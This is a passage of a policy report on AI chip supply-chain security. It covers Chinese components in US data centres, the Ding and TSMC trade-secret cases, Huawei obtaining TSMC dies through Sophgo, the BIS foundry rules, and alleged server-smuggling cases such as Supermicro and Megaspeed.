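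The largest maker, Zhongji Innolight, had 34% of a $7.7 billion market for data-centre optical components in the first quarter of 2026, by Cignal AI's estimate. More than 60% of its business is with the big American cloud companies. Those companies depend on Chinese modules, but most of the high-end lasers inside the modules come from outside China.

Electrical equipment is the other main dependence. American utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in 2022, according to Ground News' *Report Finds US AI Data Centers Rely on Chinese Power Gear*. Chinese suppliers charge 20% to 30% less than competitors, and buyers may wait up to five years for delivery. The import figures cover the whole grid, so they don't show how many transformers went to data centres, but Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military,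 secretly relies on Chinese hardware* reports that xAI used Chinese-made transformers at its data centre.

*America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, puts American imports of data-centre power equipment from all countries at more than $70 billion in 2025. The coalition campaigns to protect domestic industry, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but few people in the industry dispute the shortage.

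Evidence of tampering is weaker than evidence of dependence. The Daily Beast quotes a 2021 warning from the US National Intelligence Council that China's lead in advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks". It also quotes Anthropic's July 2025 statement that Chinese products in the AI supply chain have "periodically" turned out to contain backdoors. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Such devices could be backdoors or undocumented maintenance features, and no public case links one to an attack on an AI data centre.

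### Whether to move the suppliers

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, argues for buying parts made outside China. They consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, and they list tampering with cables, cooling or power systems before installation among the most neglected threats. They consider Chinese-made parts especially risky. Such interviews can show where specialists see weaknesses, but not how often attackers exploit them.

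Grunewald and Brass Gershovich recommend that governments first find out which data-centre parts come from China and then shift production to more trusted places. They argue that Chinese production creates lasting opportunities for tampering and gives China a way to cut off supply. They expect companies to do too little on their own, since a company does not bear all the harm that a breach does to national security. In the United States, the Commerce Department could discourage the use of Chinese parts through its rules on technology imports and its licences for chip exports.

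The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has been working on a ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers. The main objections are cost and delay. Counterpoint's analyst Neil Shah warned that cutting off Chinese suppliers would raise cloud companies' costs and leave expensive accelerators underused (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). Two large equipment vendors told Fierce Network that a ban could derail the construction of American data centres (*Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*). These vendors and their customers would pay for the change, so they have reason to exaggerate.

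Judging by Cignal AI's figures, the Chinese suppliers would still be hard to replace. The three Chinese companies most exposed to a ban have 51% of the market, or about $3.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Applied Optoelectronics, an American competitor, sold $81 million of the same kinds of product, so replacing the three would take about 48 companies of its size. Larger contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet could expand, but Cignal AI thinks that would take years. China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths and small optical parts that the replacement factories would need.

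Moving production would also leave some of the risk. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich acknowledge that products made elsewhere may be vulnerable too. CSIS notes that Chinese components often end up in equipment assembled in Vietnam, Malaysia or Mexico, and that older Chinese equipment stays in use after buyers change suppliers. The BMC flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 came from an American company.

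Most of the parts that would give an attacker the most access come from outside China. Most BMC chips come from ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, and many of Nvidia's networking chips come from its Israeli subsidiary. Chinese transceivers and transformers would mainly let an attacker interrupt a data centre's operation. China could do that more simply by delaying deliveries, which Gladstone expects if Beijing thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. Supply disruption is therefore a stronger reason for concern about these parts than espionage, and it is also a reason to build up alternative factories before banning anything.

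American policy seems to be moving slowly in that direction. In September 2026 the FCC tightened its rules on equipment containing "logic-bearing" components from companies on its security blacklist, but it left out transceivers (Lee and Cheng, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, 2026). In November it was still working on a separate transceiver ban (AsiaOne, *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech*, 2026). One option was to ban only modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second or more, which manufacturers do not expect to produce in large numbers until 2028. That would give other suppliers about two years to prepare.

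The FCC would also have to decide what makes a transceiver Chinese. Innolight has been adding factories in Thailand and Indonesia and sells outside China under the name TeraHop. Cignal AI points out that Innolight could easily avoid a rule based on the country of manufacture. A rule based on the company would be harder to avoid, but it would also exclude the factories outside China that could replace some of the lost supply.

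## Theft of chip designs and orders placed for hidden customers

A company that cannot lawfully buy advanced accelerators can try to steal the knowledge needed to make them. It can also have a foundry make them through another company that poses as the customer. Inspecting hardware does not prevent either method, because a thief takes only information and a hidden customer receives genuine, unaltered dies.

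### Two thefts that went to court

In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to ten years in prison for leaking secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years* (2026). Chen had moved to the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors said he asked former colleagues for the information so that his new employer could improve its etching machines and sell more of them to TSMC.

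The colleagues had legitimate access. TSMC discovered the leak in July 2025, when internal monitoring detected suspicious data access, according to Parameter, and by early August prosecutors had arrested six people. The court sentenced three other engineers to between two and six years in prison. It also fined Tokyo Electron's local unit NT$150 million ($4.8 million) for failing to supervise its staff. The fine is trivial for a group with annual sales above $15 billion, so the prison terms are the more serious deterrent. Tokyo Electron fired an employee over the case, Fortune (2025) reports, but maintains that no confidential data leaked.

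Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's TPU and GPU systems, its custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding was founding an AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

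The 2024 indictment alleges that Ding pasted text from the files into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google did not search his past network activity until late December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads. It did so after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means theft intended to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge overturned the espionage convictions on August 20. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* adds that the judge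 upheld the trade-secret counts but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The ruling described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Ding is appealing what remains of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

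A poorly organised theft yielded 2,000 pages, so a well-organised one could presumably yield more. Court cases also include only thieves who were caught, so they show that insiders can take valuable files but not how often this happens.

### Why stolen files are not enough

A rival could have learned a good deal about how a TPU works from Google's files, but would still have needed a factory to make one. Without a redesign, even a complete physical layout would be usable only at Google's foundry, TSMC. The cluster software was probably the most immediately useful thing Ding took, because another company could adapt its methods to chips it already had.

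Process secrets are harder to use. A file may list the temperature, gas flow and timing for a step, but those settings suit particular machines in a particular factory. Engineers elsewhere have to adjust them by running wafers, measuring the defects and trying again. Small errors matter a great deal when there are so many steps. Suppose that a process has 1,000 steps and that each die has to survive all of them:

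- if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the dies work (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰);
- if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, only about 37% work (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

(The percentages are illustrative.) A thief who copied the settings almost perfectly could therefore still lose most of the output. Information also cannot replace some machines. For example, SMIC would still lack EUV machines even if it had TSMC's files.

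Stolen knowledge is most useful to a company that already has most of what it needs. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that he had joined. CXMT already had the factories and engineers to use the information. Tokyo Electron was in a similar position, since a toolmaker can benefit from knowing how one etching step works even if it can't reproduce the others. Hiring experienced people helps too, because they know why a setting works and what to try when it doesn't.

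### How TSMC made dies for Huawei

TSMC manufactured Huawei's original Ascend 910 accelerator until American rules cut Huawei off in 2020. Huawei later released the Ascend 910B, and analysts generally assumed that SMIC made its processor die.

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found that TSMC had made the die. Identifying a chip's foundry is far easier than looking for a hardware Trojan, because the laboratory needs only one chip and can examine features found throughout the die, such as the dimensions of the transistors and wiring, which differ between foundries.

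TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. It also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered dies matching the one in the 910B. Sophgo denied any links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls on chips, added Sophgo to its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

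There are two main estimates of how many dies Huawei received. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* (Tom's Hardware). Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates about 2.9 million, from wafers that cost Huawei around $500 million, Crypto News Navigator reports. His figures imply a price of about $170 per die. The two estimates are compatible, but neither comes from published production records.

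Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, combines two of these dies. Huawei gives its speed as 1,504 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 0.76 H100e. Two million dies could make a million accelerators with a combined compute of about 760,000 H100e, roughly twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2024. Huawei already had the dies by the time the teardown exposed the arrangement.

### What a foundry can and cannot see

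An order for AI dies from Sophgo would not have looked strange. The company designed AI chips for jobs such as video analysis, and the head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, had reportedly co-founded it. Bitmain depends on TSMC's modern processes and would have had much to lose from helping Huawei, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

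A foundry also has limited knowledge of the chips it makes. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that it is difficult to judge a chip's performance from the file. If the foundry delivers bare dies or wafers, the customer can have another company package them, and that company could join several dies that each look modest into an export-controlled accelerator.

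BIS's earlier guidance did not deal with this well. It told foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But the packaging plant adds the HBM, so a foundry that sells only dies may never know that the product will include it. BIS also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed its performance limits.

These difficulties only partly excuse TSMC. Sophgo's die closely resembled one that TSMC had made for Huawei, so TSMC could have compared the two, which most foundries could not have done.

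### Why memory limits the number of accelerators

A hidden customer who gets the dies still has to find HBM. An Ascend 910C needs two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, so:

maximum number of 910Cs = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Packaging failures reduce the number of accelerators further. Using all 2.9 million dies would also take 11.6 million memory stacks, and each million stacks is enough for only 125,000 accelerators, however many dies are in stock.

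CSIS reported that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). A teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung and SK hynix as well as TSMC dies, and Notebookcheck concluded that HBM would be the production bottleneck. Patel expected China to run short of HBM by the end of 2025 because CXMT was still far from mass-producing it.

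The United States began restricting HBM itself in December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies this by citing the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. BIS announced the rule on December 2 but did not require exporters to comply with the HBM controls until December 31, which gave Chinese buyers four more weeks to stockpile HBM.

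HBM is easier to control than dies in one respect, because nearly all of it comes from three companies. But it is a standard product that a distributor can resell to many customers, whereas an Ascend die is useful only to Huawei.

Memory could become an even tighter limit if SMIC makes more dies. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of its suitable capacity for them. Ten million dies would need 40 million HBM stacks. SMIC is unlikely to give Huawei all of that capacity because it has many other customers, and American officials have given much lower estimates of its output. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If he was right, the dies from TSMC equalled several years of Huawei's production, and both dies and memory were scarce. Huawei plans to use its own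 HBM from 2026, which would weaken the American control only if it can make the stacks in large numbers.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025, BIS responded to the Sophgo affair with a rule that puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The rule applies to logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres, and the company needs a licence unless it can overcome that presumption. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that the data-centre presumption matters because some chips for other uses would otherwise escape the worldwide licence requirement.

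One way to overcome the presumption depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Apple, Broadcom and Tesla. It also recognises "authorised" designers, which need not be on the list. These must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and have no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes to BIS every three months. The foundry must also complete a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer seems to be paying too much or has named a freight company as the final destination.

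The other two ways require the finished package to contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either the foundry packages the chip itself and confirms the count, or an approved packaging company does both. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE.

The company estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the typical number of transistors per square millimetre for that process, then adding the results for all the dies. A 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a single die reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimetres. The Ascend 910B's die is about twice that size. Under this rule, TSMC would have needed a licence to supply it to Sophgo, whatever Sophgo said about its purpose.

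The test is well chosen because a foundry always knows which process it used and how large the die is, so it doesn't have to trust the customer's performance figures. The weak point is packaging. A dishonest packaging company could add more dies than it reports, so BIS accepts confirmations only from companies it has checked.

The rule also depends on enforcement. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. To keep their privileges, authorised designers originally had to apply for approved status by April 13, 2026, but BIS (2026) had meanwhile moved the deadline to December 31. After that date, an applicant can remain authorised for only 180 days.

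### The November 2026 changes

A new BIS rule restricts remote access to chips and, from November 19, 2026, narrows the ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the effect depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* that both transistor tests are now closed to designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

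| Way to overcome the presumption | January 2025 rule | After the November 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Open to designers that qualify; none with a Chinese parent can | Still open |
| Foundry packages the chip and confirms the transistor count | Open to other designers | Closed to designers with a location or parent in the listed countries |
| Approved packaging company confirms the transistor count | Open to other designers | Closed to the same designers |

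A chip designer with a Chinese parent company can't join the approved list, so its foundry now needs a licence even for a small chip. A Malaysian designer with no Chinese owner can still apply for approval.

The purpose is to stop Chinese companies from setting up a front in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI processor into chips that each stay below the transistor limit, and ordering them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. There is little public evidence that this happens on a large scale. Sophgo was openly Chinese, and the original rule would already have covered its order. But BIS blacklisted 16 entities alongside the original rule, including two from Singapore, so concern about the region is not new.

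The main objection is that the change also affects companies that have nothing to do with AI or China. 이 reports that small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor tests, and that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies may suffer. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean. A start-up in Singapore that wants a 12-nanometre chip for a camera must now get approval from Washington or wait while its foundry applies for a licence. It might instead choose an older process or a supplier outside American control.

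The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) had also raised questions about specific provisions of the original rule in comments it sent to BIS in March 2025. Morrison Foerster says some of the November changes came as a surprise, and advises designers, foundries and packaging companies to consider raising their concerns before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

The new restrictions leave an obvious route open, which makes their burden on honest designers harder to justify. A front company could register in Taiwan, Japan or Europe instead. It would have to hide its Chinese parent and answer the foundry's questions, and from January 2027 it would also need to have applied to BIS. That is harder than opening an office in Kuala Lumpur, but Sophgo's orders show that a plausible business can pass a foundry's checks for a long time. Approved designers may be another gap, because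 Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek design custom chips for other companies and BIS relies on them to know who those customers are.

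## How finished chips are diverted

Huawei's orders through Sophgo produced bare dies, for which Huawei then had to find memory and a packaging plant, whereas a finished server needs neither. If American rules bar a Chinese company from buying a server, it can pay someone else to buy one. The main difficulty is hiding who the real customer is.

Most public knowledge of such purchases comes from indictments, whose contents are allegations until a defendant admits them or prosecutors prove them in court. The largest case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. It has so far produced one guilty plea and no trial.

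### Where sellers lose sight of the user

A server often passes from its maker through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data-centre operator, which may then rent it out. Knowledge of the end user can disappear at three points:

1. A server maker that sells to a distributor gets a purchase order and a statement of who will use the machines. The distributor may simply have copied the statement from its own customer.
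2. A reseller that sells to an operator may never have visited the operator's building, and can't tell whether the servers stay there.
3. An operator that rents out servers knows who pays the bill, but not necessarily on whose behalf.

The end-user statement is weak evidence because it comes from the buyer, who has the most to gain if it is false. In March 2025 Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, described a case in which suspects allegedly misled suppliers about who would use servers made by Dell and Supermicro, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators were trying to find out whether they had gone further. Police raided 22 locations and charged three men with fraud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*.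 The fraud and the link to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, are allegations.

Nvidia's published revenue can't be used to work out where its chips are. In 2024 Singapore became the company's second-largest source of revenue by location, and many people suspected large-scale smuggling. Nvidia replied, reasonably, that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the billing address is not where the GPUs end up.

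Even a truthful statement describes only the buyer's plans at the time of sale. The owner can move or resell a server at any time during its working life, and the original seller has no routine way of finding out.

### How intermediaries hide the buyer

The profits attract people from outside the chip business. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages that a New York marketing executive allegedly sent in March 2024 to recruit partners. He called the business "lucrative", with millions of dollars in profit on each order. His business partner allegedly told him to delete every reference to China.

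In many schemes, a front company orders the chips in its own name. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that a Tampa property company called Janford Realtor bought GPUs for customers in China. The company had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Gerut reports that prosecutors say 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China this way through Thailand and Malaysia, and that law enforcement stopped two further attempts.

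Shipping chips through a third country makes the paperwork look correct. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors acknowledge that neither destination required a licence at the time. An American customs officer reading the documents would have found nothing wrong. The alleged offence was the onward shipment, which began outside the United States.

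Smugglers also describe the goods falsely. A Houston company and its owner, Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling AI hardware out of the United States, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu inspected the chips in person in November 2024, then sent shipping papers that listed them as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The chips went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong without a licence. In the same investigation, an undercover agent saw warehouse workers in New Jersey put labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN, on Nvidia GPUs, according to CyberScoop. The charges against the two other businessmen the department named were still allegations when it announced them.

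Diversion is probably hardest to detect when a genuine data-centre operator orders more servers than it installs and passes on the rest. The operator has a building, staff and paying customers, so it can answer the seller's usual questions truthfully. An investigator can compare the order with the site's electricity supply. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site with 10 megawatts for its servers can run about 1,000 of them. If the operator has ordered 2,000, the seller should ask where the others are going. There may be a good answer, such as a second site under construction.

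Sellers' checks stop some orders. The marketing executive's group allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for China, and named false end users in Thailand. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Refused orders rarely become public, so the known cases probably make these checks look less effective than they are.

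### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant.

The main public record is the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which states that every fact in it should be treated as an allegation. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang directed executives of "Company-1", a company in Southeast Asia, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its site in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked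 boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence to send them there.

Company-1's purchases from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion, a figure that news reports often give as the value of what the defendants diverted. Prosecutors put a figure on the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers, equal to about a fifth of the two-year total, allegedly went to China. They also say that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole scheme, so they presumably believe the total diverted is much higher.

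As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that suggested Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

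EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The defendants had allegedly set up thousands of these replicas where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases.

The US Commerce Department carried out its own inspection that December. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to help move labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, Sun allegedly pretended to be an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The recordings are the best evidence made public so far, since they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

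Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). (EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, but AsiaOne had reported the plea a month earlier.) The agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge is to sentence him in September 2027. His plea doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang knew, and a jury may discount his testimony because he has an interest in pleasing the prosecutors.

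Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

Supermicro has cut ties with all three men, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argues that the men deceived the company too. The allegations partly support him, because they say the August dummies were meant to fool Supermicro's own compliance staff. But one of the three was a director and senior vice president, which makes it harder to separate the company from the conduct. Supermicro says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

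Prosecutors have not named Company-1 or the customers in China. Bloomberg's unnamed sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI cloud project, and said that Alibaba was among the final customers. Reuters said in *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this. Alibaba denies any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). The identification is weaker evidence than the indictment because its sources are anonymous and no one has offered to prove it in court.

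### Megaspeed's unexplained GPUs

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that launched in 2023, rents out Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba is one of its customers. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of that hardware, including 136,000 GPUs. These figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

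Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres, it saw tens of thousands fewer GPUs than the company had imported. American officials noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. If all 136,000 GPUs used as much power as those in an H100 server, they would need about 170 megawatts before cooling.

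BIS inspectors who visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in late 2024 reportedly found servers still in sealed crates. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion* suggests that the servers might have been intended for re-export. The data centre might also have lacked the electricity to run them, since operators often receive servers before a building is ready. The missing GPUs could have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not visited.

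The innocent explanation would require Megaspeed to leave expensive GPUs idle, though. It paid roughly $34,000 per GPU, if the import value covers little besides the GPUs and their servers. Every 10,000 idle GPUs would therefore tie up about $340 million, and they would lose value as newer models came out. A company might accept that for a few months, but probably not for years.

MEXC reports that Megaspeed rejects the allegations and says it follows all applicable rules, including American export controls. Nvidia says that it found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, operates entirely outside China and offers a permitted cloud service. But C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Chinese ownership would not prove that any chips had been diverted, and renting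 GPUs in Malaysia to Alibaba was generally lawful at the time.

Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips, but this has been neither admitted nor proved. Singapore's police have confirmed an investigation into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to CryptoRank's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*. In late 2025, American agencies were examining whether restricted hardware had gone to China, and in September 2026 C4ADS described Megaspeed as still under American scrutiny.

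### The Keelung indictment

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation GPU. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that would be 592 GPUs.

This case is small compared with Supermicro's, but the allegation is more precise because it gives the number of machines rather than the value of sales. Prosecutors do not claim that the other 56 servers reached China. Officials may have stopped them, or the evidence of where they went may be too weak for a charge.

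The case matters partly because Taiwanese prosecutors brought it. Most AI servers are first shipped from Taiwan, where these prosecutors, unlike American agents, can make arrests and seize goods. They can also act before a server has passed through several other countries.

### What C4ADS found in public records

Criminal cases include only the schemes that investigators discovered. C4ADS looked for others in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, and published the results in September 2026.

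| | Purchases by Chinese institutions | Shipments through other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2025 to January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Found | At least 56 restricted Nvidia chips | 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs |
| Value | $1.7 million | About $13.4 million |
| Route | Little-known suppliers, within larger contracts | Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China |

Most of the buyers in the first column were universities and research institutes with ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. A purchase record is good evidence that an institution ordered a chip, but not of how the chip got to China. Some of the chips could have entered the country before the United States restricted them.

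The average shipment in the second column was worth about $268,000. The 750 servers in the failed Thai order would have cost about $227,000 each, so a typical shipment was probably a single server or a box of loose GPUs. The alleged Supermicro scheme was far larger, moving $510 million worth of hardware in three weeks. Small shipments may really be common, or large smugglers may be better at keeping chip names out of their documents.

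A sample this small can show that a route exists and what sort of buyer uses it, but not how much passes through, because nobody knows what share of diverted chips appears in such records. If the records captured a tenth of all shipments by value, the $13.4 million would imply a total of $134 million. If they captured a thousandth, the total would be $13.4 billion. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name explicitly, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. That is probably right, but the study gives no basis for estimating by how much. The number of recorded shipments on each route also doesn't show which route is busiest, since some countries publish more detailed trade data than others.

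### Nvidia's response

Nvidia used to dismiss reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and claim there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. After the guilty pleas by Hsu and Sun, Nvidia can no longer deny diversion in general, but it may still be right about a particular customer such as Megaspeed.

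Nvidia now stresses that its partners must comply with the rules and that its own checks have contributed to prosecutions. It told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems. This argument is strongest for the newest products. CoreWeave spent months with Nvidia's engineers getting its first Vera Rubin rack to work, and a smuggler's customer would have no such help. But the Supermicro and Keelung cases involved ordinary servers, which many engineers know how to run. Chinese buyers were allegedly willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for them without support.

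Government officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, according to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*. On November 30, 2026, the company announced a new compliance officer who will report to both its chief executive and its board, EconoTimes reports. Reporting to the board should make it harder for a sales manager to overrule the officer, but it will help less with resellers that Nvidia doesn't know about.

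### Which controls failed

The table shows the check that should have caught each alleged diversion. The entry for Keelung is an inference from the alleged exports.

| Case | Status | Control | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Admitted by Sun, denied by Liaw; Chang has not appeared | Seller's holds and audits; US inspection | Executives allegedly removed the holds, and inspectors saw dummies |
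| Megaspeed | Under investigation; denied | Comparing imports with installed GPUs | Officials found a gap only after the imports |
| Keelung | Alleged | Export checks in Taiwan | 74 servers allegedly got through |
| Houston | Admitted by the company and its owner | Shipping declaration | The declaration was false |
| Tampa | Alleged | Vetting of the buyer | A property company with no completed deals allegedly bought GPUs |
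| Singapore | Alleged | End-user statement | Middlemen allegedly lied to the server suppliers |
| Thai orders | Alleged | Seller's compliance checks | Nothing; the orders failed |

In most of these cases, someone relied on information from a person who had a reason to lie. Stronger evidence came from sources the suspects did not control, such as customs records, an undercover agent and surveillance cameras. Asking buyers for more documents would therefore add little unless the seller checked them with a third party, such as the landlord named in a lease or the site's electricity supplier.

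Counting boxes is also a poor way to inspect servers, because some may be replicas. A replica can carry the right serial number but can't run a program, so an inspector can detect it by switching it on and trying to run one. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were fakes, testing 30 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). At the August 2025 audit, where most or all of the servers were allegedly fakes, testing two or three would probably have been enough to find one. The test works only if an honest inspector chooses the servers and the warehouse has enough power to run them.

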